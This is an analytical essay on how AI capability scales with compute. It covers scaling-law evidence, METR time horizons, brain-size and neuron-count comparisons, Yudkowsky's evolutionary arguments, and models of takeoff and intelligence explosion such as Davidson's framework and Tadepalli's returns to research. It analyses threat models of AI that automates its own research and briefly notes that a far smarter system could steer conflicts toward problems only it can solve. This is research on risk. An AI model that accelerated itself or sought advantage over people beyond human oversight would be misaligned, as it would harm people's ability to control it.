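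The evidence is a little weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues used a type of curve that can never slope downwards, so its rise alone is not evidence that more compute helps. A better test is how well the curve predicts the performance of later models. The share of those models that fell below the curve differed from the predicted share by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. Knowing a model's compute therefore improved the predictions, but only moderately.

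Post-training also improved scores more in some subjects than in others. Before post-training, models already scored close to what they could attain on tests of knowledge, but far below it in mathematics. So initial training compute seems to limit what developers can get out of a model, but reaching that limit still takes a lot of work in some fields, and developers keep finding ways to raise it.

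### The algorithm decides what compute buys

The formula from Ho and colleagues assumes that better algorithms give the same benefit at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that processes text one token at a time. They trained small versions of both, with at most 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to bring the reducible loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5.

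A small difference in exponents can produce this pattern. If ten times the compute cuts one network's reducible loss by 19 percent and another's by 15 percent, the second network needs about 20 times the compute for a 19 percent cut. The ratio of the second network's compute to the first's, at equal reductions in loss, therefore doubles with every tenfold increase in the first's compute.

Other improvements to the transformer since 2017, such as better ways to represent the order of words, helped about equally at every size the team tested. Together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the compute used to train a leading model in 2023, and estimated that all the innovations they considered would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3,360 compared with an LSTM. The switch to transformers and the discovery that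 developers should increase data as fast as model size produced 88 percent of this reduction, measured in orders of magnitude. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total reduction might be only a factor of 20.

The extrapolation goes far beyond any model they trained, and they did not test improvements in data. A better-tuned LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. But if the pattern holds, much of what people call algorithmic progress appears only when developers also buy more hardware. If a company built ever larger transformers of the same modern design, its efficiency would seem to improve by about 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer. The definition of effective compute multiplies hardware by algorithmic efficiency as if they were independent, and these results suggest that they are not.

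In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that can use more computation, especially search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He drew his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built their own understanding into programs. This helped at first, but those programs later lost to simpler ones on faster machines.

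The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the successful systems still relied on human ingenuity. Image-recognition networks worked so well partly because people had designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. A network without that design would need many more examples to learn to do this. On this view, researchers had moved their knowledge from the rules of a program to the structure of a network.

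The comparison with LSTMs supports parts of both arguments. A transformer has very little built-in knowledge of language, and its advantage grows with computation, as Sutton would expect. But by the team's estimate, a developer who had spent a leading model's 2023 budget on an LSTM would have wasted more than 99 percent of it. Someone had to invent the transformer before that money could buy much. Computation also helps researchers recognise such an invention, because a method whose advantage grows with scale may look unremarkable in a small test.

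### Are logarithmic returns small?

A capability score that rises by 0.39 points for every tenfold increase in compute sounds like a poor return. Whether it is depends on what a point is worth. Ho and colleagues give a formula for converting a model's score into a time horizon, in minutes:

H = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

GPT-4's score of 1.60 converts to about 4 minutes and GPT-5's score of 2.65 to about 3 hours. Putting the formula for C into the formula for H gives

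H ∝ F^(3.69 × 0.168) = F^0.62

Ten times the training compute therefore multiplies the time horizon by about 4.2, and doubling the horizon takes about three times the compute. Returns still diminish, because the horizon grows more slowly than the compute, but they are substantial. The next table applies the formulas to two increases in compute. The second column of results is only an illustration, since nobody has scaled up a single method by a factor of a million.

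| Measure | Ten times the compute | A million times the compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss, by the 2020 law | 11% lower | 50% lower |
| Typical probability of the right token, starting at 1 in 400 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 20 |
| Capability score | 0.39 points higher | 2.3 points higher |
| Time horizon | 4.2 times as long | about 5,000 times as long |

The exponent of 0.62 is rough. Ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8 to 5.5, depending on which of the three LLaMA families' values of k is used. The conversion comes from models of different generations, whose developers had both added compute and improved training for long tasks. Scaling up one model without those improvements might extend its horizon more slowly.

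*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides a partly independent check. It compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, plotting the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute. A power law would appear as a straight line on this plot. The points fell close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, and a single slope for both families explained 91 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests. The lines levelled off somewhat at the top, perhaps partly because Meta trained its larger Llama models on the same text as the smaller ones, so the extra compute was not well balanced between model size and data. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95 percent. However, most of the horizons were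 estimated from other benchmarks, and the comparison covered only two families.

In January, METR (2026) updated its direct measurements and estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole period and every 130.8 days since 2023. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on November 20, 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The longest horizon in March 2025 had been about an hour.

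Individual estimates are imprecise because few tasks are hard enough to test the best models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an uncertainty interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The measure is also narrow, since most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Task lengths are based on how long a capable person who is new to the project would take, and someone who knew it well would be faster. METR found similar growth in other fields, but expects horizons across all valuable kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

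Training compute alone cannot account for this pace. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the horizon scales with compute to the power of 0.62, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.7 a year, or about 1.4 doublings. METR's figure for the period since 2023 implies 2.8 doublings a year, and its latest figure implies 3.3. More than half of the recent growth must have come from better methods, more inference compute, or training that the usual estimates of compute leave out.

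Whitfill and colleagues would attribute much of that remainder to compute as well. In their model, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and only the compute available for those experiments limits their progress. Halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the earlier trend. For 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years.

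Progress in 2026 has been much faster than either path. At METR's latest rate, a horizon of 27 hours would reach a working month of 167 hours in less than ten months. The acceleration also fits the model poorly, because the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to less than four, while Epoch AI's figures show no matching acceleration in training compute. Compute for experiments may have grown faster than compute for training, which would partly explain the mismatch. But the model's assumption that researchers' labour makes no difference looks doubtful now that AI systems do a good deal of the research.

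### Fifty IQ points for every tenfold increase

An online essay from 2026 estimated that ten times the effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. It based this on a comparison between human test results and AI benchmark scores. People's chance of solving a typical test question rises from 10 to 90 percent as their IQ increases by about 50 points. AI systems' scores on a typical benchmark rise from 10 to 90 percent in about a year, during which effective compute grows roughly tenfold.

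If this is right, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 orders of magnitude more effective compute, which is probably more than physics allows with any foreseeable technology. The essay still holds that logarithmic returns could be dangerous, because a system 100 points above its opponents could find many problems that it would nearly always solve and they nearly never would, and could try to turn any conflict into one of them.

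A commenter objected that benchmark designers determine the shape of benchmark curves. Nobody publishes a test that existing models already pass, and designers mix easy and hard questions so that the test will last. The width of the curve may therefore reflect how people write benchmarks more than it reflects intelligence.

In the results from Mertens and colleagues, log-odds on MMLU-Pro rise by 0.79 for each tenfold increase in compute. Climbing from 10 to 90 percent, a rise of 4.4 in log-odds, therefore takes 5.6 orders of magnitude of compute rather than one. The essay's method would then make a tenfold increase worth about 9 IQ points. The essay also cites a project that gives AI systems an unpublished IQ test, on which the best score rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in mid-2026. That is 15 to 20 points for each tenfold increase, though the essay treats it as a lower bound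 because AI systems find some kinds of question much harder than people do. The highest of the three estimates is more than five times the lowest.

IQ is also a poor unit for minds far above the human range. On the usual scale, psychologists assign scores to follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About one person in 2,300 scores above 150. By the same curve, an IQ of 200 would occur in one person in roughly 75 billion, about nine times the number of people alive. Nobody can say what such a person could do, so it is hard to know what the next 50 points would add.

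### Why practical effects have to decide

Exponential growth in compute produces steady progress in the capability score but exponential progress in the time horizon, so, as with chess ratings, changing the scale cannot show whether the returns are large.

Neither scale is inherently the correct one. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, small updates would count for far too much. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and its successor, Opus 4.6, about 12, so that one update would have added more capability than all earlier AI research combined. But a logarithmic scale can make important changes look trivial. An employee who can work alone for a month is useful in ways that one who needs new instructions every hour is not, even though only seven or eight doublings separate them.

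A more informative measure is what people can do with a better model that they could not do before. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures from the company's own researchers. From March to October 2026, the share of tasks that its AI agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 percent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for work of four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely by kind of work: 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI says humans are still central to the research.

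These results are impressive, but well below what the benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Naam, used capability scores to predict the length of task that OpenAI's and Google's models should complete 80 percent of the time. The prediction was 33 times too long for OpenAI's internal work, where the measured length was about 16 minutes, and 41 times too long for Google's, where it was about 9 minutes. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

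Some of this gap comes from the way METR times its tasks. An expert who already knows a project may finish up to ten times as fast as a newcomer, so the same work counts as a much shorter task inside a company. That would still leave a factor of three or four. Real work also has vaguer goals than benchmark tasks, and often no program can check the result. The 80 percent reliability requirement matters too, because OpenAI's agents complete almost half of two-to-four-hour tasks but succeed four times out of five only on tasks that take minutes. Naam also finds that the gap grew between June and October. If it keeps growing, each further tenfold increase in compute will lengthen the tasks people can delegate by less than the factor of 4.2 measured on benchmarks.

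The practical effect most relevant to arguments about takeoff is on the speed of AI research. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80 percent of it to the use of AI in research, though it considered that share very uncertain. So the models produced by past spending on training may now also be helping researchers get more from the next round.

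The 1.9 figure comes from Anthropic's own capability index, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement. The figure also compares the recent pace with a period when progress may have been unusually slow. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check which explanation fits better.

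## What brain size shows about computation and intelligence

In 2013, Yudkowsky looked for evidence in human evolution, the only process known to have produced general intelligence, because he had no large language models to measure. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Humans have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees cannot grasp the number thirty-seven. If such a small difference in hardware can accompany this large a gap in ability, a machine with more computation and a better design might surpass humans by as much.

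### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky is more careful in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he writes that the difference in size "tells us very little" on its own, because most of the differences between the two species are almost certainly in the brain's algorithms. Natural selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if our ancestor *Australopithecus* had needed only a brain four times as large to become human, the change would probably have taken much less than five million years.

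Yudkowsky thinks evolution rules out the pessimistic view that each further gain in intelligence always takes exponentially more hardware. Our ancestors did not need brains a hundred times as large, even after millions of years of better algorithms. Evolution also did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and he thinks selection for intelligence probably grew stronger along the way, which would have sped up the later steps.

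A single comparison also cannot show how intelligence scales with brain size. The fourfold increase in brain size from *Australopithecus* to humans came with a large gain in intelligence, but this does not show how much another fourfold increase would add. The same difference would appear if returns were logarithmic, as they are for AI capability scores, with each fourfold increase adding the same amount.

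Yudkowsky's other argument concerns the human brain's energy use, which is about 20 percent of the body's supply. If a mutation allowed the same thinking for 19 percent, and extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favor the saving and the brain would shrink. Our ancestors' brains instead grew as their algorithms improved. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. More efficient lamps, for example, can lead people to spend more on lighting. Yudkowsky infers that larger brains still produced better thinking, and that better thinking still led to more surviving offspring.

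That inference is sound, but as Yudkowsky acknowledges, it reveals little about how large the gains were. Reproductive success also depends on competition. If people mainly had to outwit one another, a slightly better brain could have been a net reproductive advantage without solving many new problems.

Brain size also stopped increasing, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do today. Difficult births could explain the limit, but Yudkowsky doubts that it was strict, because many people have larger-than-average heads without harm to their mothers. He concludes that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in recent evolution. Either larger brains no longer improved thinking much, or better thinking no longer led to many more children.

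### Why elephants and whales are not the cleverest animals

Brain size alone does not determine intelligence. An African elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human one, but elephants are not cleverer than people. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted the neurons in one elephant's brain by grinding the tissue into a uniform suspension, staining the cell nuclei and counting samples under a microscope. The elephant had 257 billion neurons, compared with an average of 86 billion in people. But 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The team suspects that the elephant needs so many there to control its trunk. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer involved in higher thinking, had only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human number.

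The team had previously proposed that intelligence depends on the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together. The elephant contradicted that, so they narrowed the claim to the cortex. Changing a hypothesis to fit a new result is a weakness, and whales offered a better test because the group predicted their numbers in advance. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, found 3.2 billion cortical neurons, close to the prediction. They also list earlier counts made with the same method:

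| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion |
| Giraffe | 700 g | 1.7 billion |
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion |
| African elephant | 4,420 g | 5.6 billion |

In most mammals, a larger cortex has larger and more widely spaced neurons. In primates, the spacing hardly changes, so the number of neurons grows almost in proportion to the size of the cortex. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* compares a gorilla with a young giraffe. Both have a cortex of about 400 grams, but the gorilla's has an estimated five times as many neurons.

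Other researchers get much higher neuron counts for whales. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, examined thin slices of brain from ten pilot whales and estimated an average of 37.2 billion cortical neurons, almost twice their figure for humans. They concluded that the number of neurons does not explain why humans are cleverer. The scaling rule that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues used predicts only about 3 billion for a closely related pilot whale species.

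The 2025 study attributes the high figures to poor sampling. An earlier estimate from slices put the minke whale at 12.8 billion neurons, but it used only 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. Mortensen and colleagues counted about 200 per animal. A sample that small would have a random error of only about 7 percent if it represented the whole cortex, so a twelvefold disagreement requires a systematic error in one of the methods. Nobody has yet used both methods on the same pilot whale, and the 2025 study examined only one minke whale.

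Even if the lower counts are right, they only remove elephants and whales as counterexamples to the link between neuron count and intelligence. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues expect the minke whale's intelligence to fall between that of monkeys and great apes, but they infer this from its neuron count and did not test any whales. They add that the whale's cortical neurons have fewer branches and connection points than a giraffe's, so the amount of computation per neuron may differ between species.

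Neuron counts also make the difference between humans and chimpanzees more puzzling. Humans have only about two to three times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that the human brain has the proportions expected of a primate and stands out only for its total number of neurons. But *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, cites three studies in which the person with the most cortical neurons had at least twice as many as the person with the fewest. One of these studies found people with as few as 7.2 billion. Some of the variation may be measurement error, but if the lowest counts are right, some people have about as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee, so the number alone cannot explain the difference between the species.

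### Brain size and test scores in people

Comparing people with one another avoids many of the differences between species. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 194 samples totaling more than 26,000 people who had taken an intelligence test and had their brain volume measured by a scan. The correlation between brain volume and test scores was 0.24, though it ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the samples and methods chosen. Researchers also seem to publish high correlations more readily than low ones, and two corrections for this bias lowered the estimate to about 0.2.

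Squaring the correlation, as with factor loadings, gives 0.24² = 0.058, so brain volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in scores. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average would score, on average, 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 IQ points above the mean. But among people with the same brain size, scores would still have a standard deviation of 14.6 points, barely less than the 15 points for the whole population.

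Nave, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, tried to rule out other explanations. Taller people tend to have larger brains, for instance, and a wealthy upbringing might improve both brain growth and test scores. The team used scans of 13,608 adults from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and published its analysis plan beforehand. After adjusting for sex, age, height, social status and genetic ancestry, it found that brain size had a correlation of 0.19 with scores on a short reasoning test and 0.12 with years of education.

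The test had only 13 questions and a two-minute limit, and people's scores on different occasions correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69. Such noise lowers the measured correlation with brain size, and correcting for it would raise 0.19 to at most about 0.24. Better tests tend to produce higher correlations. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* cites a reanalysis of earlier studies of healthy adults that found a correlation of 0.31 overall and up to 0.39 with the best tests. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports 0.276 for a larger UK Biobank sample, which probably includes many of the people Nave and colleagues studied.

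| Evidence | People | Correlation | Variation explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First brain-scan study (1991) | 40 | 0.51 | 26% |
| Pietschnig and colleagues | over 26,000 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Nave and colleagues, reasoning test | 13,608 | 0.19 | 4% |
| Nave and colleagues, education | 13,608 | 0.12 | 1% |
| Larger UK Biobank sample | 18,426 | 0.276 | 8% |

Brain size therefore explains little of the difference in IQ between people, partly because their brains are so similar in size. A much larger brain could still help a lot. If one standard deviation is about a tenth of average brain volume, each successive 10 percent increase in volume goes with about 3.6 IQ points. At that rate, tripling brain volume would add about 40 points. This assumes that size causes the higher scores and that the same rate holds far outside the human range, and no study has tested the second assumption.

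There are reasons to doubt that differences in brain size explain differences in intelligence. Yudkowsky mentions that good nutrition or resistance to parasites in childhood could improve both brain growth and intelligence. Men's brains are substantially larger than women's on average, yet the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence, so other features of the brain can evidently make up for size. John von Neumann achieved far more than twice as much as an average person without having a brain twice as large, which Yudkowsky takes as a sign that something other than size can produce large differences in scientific output.

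### Language and culture as a threshold

The rival explanation is that humans owe most of their success to language and accumulated knowledge. On this view, larger brains mattered because they took our ancestors past the threshold at which each generation could build on what earlier ones had learned. Chollet similarly argues that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation.

Suppose each generation makes 100 discoveries and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If it passes on nothing, every generation knows 100 things. If it passes on 90 percent, the total levels off at 1,000, and at 99 percent it levels off at 10,000. A small improvement in memory or teaching can therefore multiply a society's knowledge by ten, even if no individual gets better at discovering things.

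Yudkowsky sets out this case against his own view at length. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and can share what they know, and some humans can grasp abstract ideas such as algebra. If these advantages explain most of the difference between the species, larger brains and better algorithms explain little of it. Each advantage might also be available only once. For example, a species that already has language cannot gain as much from it again. A machine with a larger "brain" therefore need not surpass humans by as much as humans surpass chimpanzees.

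His first reply is that culture depended on better brains. He thinks chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years, even if a device could copy skills directly from one to another. Communication and individual intelligence were both necessary, so it makes little sense to credit only one of them. This is a persuasive argument against the claim that brains did not matter. But it is compatible with a threshold, because brains might have needed to reach a certain level, after which further improvement brought much smaller gains.

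He also doubts that humans have gained all they can from sharing knowledge. The printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did, which is surprising if the main benefit came with the first words. AI systems that copy skills directly could gain even more from sharing. The calculation above gives this reply some support. As the share of knowledge that people pass on approaches 100 percent, the total depends increasingly on how fast they make new discoveries, which better minds could still speed up.

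If the threshold explanation is right, more computation may help today's language models learn more from the written record, but it cannot give them the one-time gain from having a culture, because they already start from that record.

### What carries over to machines

AI researchers estimated the returns to training compute by training models of several sizes with the same method and on similar data. Evolution provides no such comparison, because the wiring of brains and the upbringing of children changed as brains grew. According to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30 percent of the neocortex in humans but 17 percent in chimpanzees. If the whole neocortex is about three times as large in humans, the prefrontal part is about five times as large. Nobody knows what an ape could do with a human-sized brain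 but a chimpanzee's wiring and upbringing.

The number of connections in a brain is also more like a model's number of parameters than its training compute, which depends on how much data the model learns from as well. As a rough comparison, tripling training compute about doubles the length of task that a language model can complete. If brains followed a similar rule, the larger human brain would explain only a small part of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, and better algorithms and culture would have to explain the rest.

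The width of the birth canal and the amount of food our ancestors could gather limited the size of their brains, but neither limits the size of a data centre. Our ancestors' brains took five million years to quadruple in size, while developers have recently more than quadrupled training compute every year. Brain evolution therefore did not include increases as large as those AI companies routinely make in compute.

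Yudkowsky's most useful point for AI is that hardware and algorithms can raise each other's value. The comparison between transformers and LSTMs suggests that extra hardware is more worthwhile with a better algorithm. Yudkowsky also argues that if our ancestors had been limited to brains the size of a spider's, natural selection might never have favoured better algorithms, because they would have helped so little. He thinks an AI design that improves itself only slowly might start to improve rapidly if someone ran it on a hundred thousand times as much hardware, but he sees almost no way to estimate how likely this is. He also considers it pointless to use the growth of computing power alone to predict when AI will arrive, as forecasts based on the brain's hardware do, because the amount of computation a given ability requires changes whenever the algorithms improve.

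## What fast-takeoff arguments need from the link

Better algorithms reduce the computation an ability requires, so recent takeoff forecasts combine hardware and algorithms into a single measure called effective compute. Tom Davidson built an influential model of this kind at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His result depends heavily on how much more effective compute is needed to go from AI that can do some of people's mental work to AI that can do all of it.

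### Davidson's compute-centric framework

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defines takeoff as the time between two kinds of AI. The weaker could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and the stronger could automate all of them. To estimate that time, he divides a distance by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute a developer needs to train the stronger AI. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four orders of magnitude, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. The speed is the rate at which developers increase the effective compute of the largest training run:

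effective compute = software × (FLOP per dollar) × dollars spent

If AI did none of the research, Davidson's simplest calculation gives growth of half an order of magnitude a year, so the crossing would take eight years. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks lengthens this to 12 years. Letting AI take over a growing share of research on chips and algorithms shortens it to five. Davidson repeated the simulation with many values for the uncertain inputs, and the median crossing took about three years. It took less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than a decade in another tenth.

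In Davidson's model, the distance depends on the link between computation and intelligence. Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount. His companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gives a central guess of 10³⁶ FLOP. If the figure were 10³¹, he would raise his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year from about 25 to 40 percent. The model has no separate term for data, so it cannot represent a skill that AI can learn only from new information about the world.

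Some of Davidson's evidence for a small compute gap between AI that can do 20 percent of tasks and AI that can do all of them comes from brains. Humans have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees, and training a model three times as large on three times as much data takes about ten times the compute. If a tenfold increase were enough to close the gap, developers could do it very quickly. But Davidson points out that this comparison puts intelligence on a single scale. An AI with great strengths and great weaknesses might automate 20 percent of tasks long before it could do the rest. Machines may already have taken over more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, though the methods used to automate those tasks came nowhere near doing all of them. So the length of takeoff depends partly on whether AI capability is one general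 quantity.

Some of these numbers now look out of date. Davidson expected human investment to raise effective compute by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.4 later, but Genewein and colleagues put current growth at about one. At that rate, crossing the 10,000-fold gap, whose size is still a guess, would take about four years even without help from AI. Davidson's median date for human-level AI was 2043, while Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, tentatively extrapolate that AI will carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

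Davidson simulated chips, spending and software together, but much recent research is about what better software could do on a fixed stock of hardware. Chan and colleagues explain that a developer can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

### The condition for acceleration on fixed hardware

Suppose a developer has a fixed number of chips and AI does all the research. Let S be the efficiency of the software, so that doubling S is worth as much as doubling the hardware. Capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, with the slope k that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models:

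C = k · ln(S)

Suppose also that each extra point of capability multiplies the quality of the AI's research by the same factor, e^a. Quality then grows as

exp(a · C) = exp(a · k · ln(S)) = S^(ak)

The exponential cancels the logarithm. Better software also lets the same chips run S times as many copies of the AI, or run each copy S times as fast. Total research input is therefore

R = S · S^(ak) = S^(1 + ak)

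Research has diminishing returns of two kinds. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so the pace of progress rises only with R^λ, where λ is at most 1. With λ = 0.6, twice the research input raises the pace by 52 percent. Ideas also get harder to find as software improves, which the model represents with a factor S^(−β). With β = 0.7, the same research input produces only 62 percent of the earlier growth rate once S has doubled. Together, these give

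growth rate of S ∝ R^λ · S^(−β) = S^(λ(1 + ak) − β)

Progress accelerates if the exponent is positive, which means λ(1 + ak) exceeds β. If the two are equal, software grows at a constant percentage rate. If β is larger, software keeps improving but its growth rate falls. The next table uses invented values of λ and β to show how the growth rate changes after S has doubled ten times, a roughly thousandfold improvement.

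| λ | β | ak | λ(1 + ak) | Growth rate after ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.60 | half the starting rate |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 1.15 times the starting rate |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 6.6 times the starting rate |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | twice the starting rate |

Logarithmic returns therefore do not rule out an intelligence explosion. In the third row, capability rises only with the logarithm of effective compute, but progress still accelerates strongly because each point of capability improves research quality so much. That row assumes that research quality rises in proportion to the time horizon, which makes ak equal to 0.62. If each point of capability only doubled research quality, ak would be about 0.12. Whether returns are large enough depends on a as well as the slope k, and nobody has measured a.

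An explosion is also possible when ak is zero, as in the last row. The AI then never becomes a better researcher, but there are more copies of it and they think faster. This is the speed explosion that Chalmers distinguished from an intelligence explosion, except that it comes from better software instead of faster chips. A takeoff argument of this kind doesn't need the premise that computation makes a mind more intelligent, as long as the AI is already good enough to do the research.

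The formula overstates the effect of some improvements in S because it counts every improvement as both greater capability and more copies. A better training method may produce a more capable model of the same size, but the same chips cannot run more copies of it unless developers also reduce the computation each copy needs.

### Diminishing returns and the proportionality thesis

The nearest equivalent of Chalmers's proportionality thesis in this model is that AI researchers improve at least as fast as the research gets harder, so that λ(1 + ak) is at least β. His comparison between Turing and an average person is a reason to think ak is greater than zero, but it is not evidence about the size of β.

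Thorstad's objections mainly concern β. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, and that bottlenecks and physical limits will also slow any self-improvement. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. If intelligence is like chip density, each further gain will take much more work than the last.

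The same figures also support a reply. Chip density doubled about 20 times in those four decades, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is only a little more than four doublings. Each doubling of researchers therefore went with nearly five doublings of density. If each doubling of density had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated enormously. It did not, because better chips do not produce more human researchers. Diminishing returns of the kind Thorstad describes are therefore compatible with an explosion, provided the product of the research can itself do research.

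Thorstad is still right that nobody can take the outcome for granted. It depends partly on what economists call the returns to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In the notation above, r equals λ/β, so progress accelerates if r(1 + ak) is greater than 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares his estimate of r with published estimates by Ho and Whitfill, Davidson and Houlden, and Erdil and colleagues.

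| Kind of software | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Running language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which supports acceleration even if ak is zero, but most of the ranges include 1. At the chess estimate of 0.83, progress accelerates only if ak is greater than 0.2, so acceleration would depend on the link between computation and research ability.

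Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all the research and returns (r) stayed at 1.2 to 1.9, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. The calculation leaves out every bottleneck except diminishing returns, and they consider the evidence preliminary.

### Whether more copies can replace better ones

In models with a single research input, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This assumption also conflicts with Vinge's example of a dog that gains nothing from a thousand years of thinking.

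Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks that all contribute to the result. AI can do a share α of them, and people have to do the rest. However many copies of the AI there are, research output cannot exceed

L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here L is what the human researchers would produce without AI, and σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, unlimited copies of it could raise output at most about 370-fold, but if it can do only 26 percent, they could only slightly more than double output. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. That measure differs from α, the share of tasks AI can do, because AI also helps with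 much of the remaining work.

An explosion in this model still requires the returns in efficiency to exceed 1. The share of tasks that only people can do must also shrink fast enough, which Tadepalli expresses as a separate return that must exceed 1. So the case where ak is zero works only if AI can already do all of the research, because otherwise the human tasks eventually hold back everything else.

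Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of its test tasks to estimate how fast the human share shrinks. He finds that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. After subtracting the part of the trend that comes from more compute, he estimates the return at 3.45 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22). He estimates the return for efficiency at only 1.07. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

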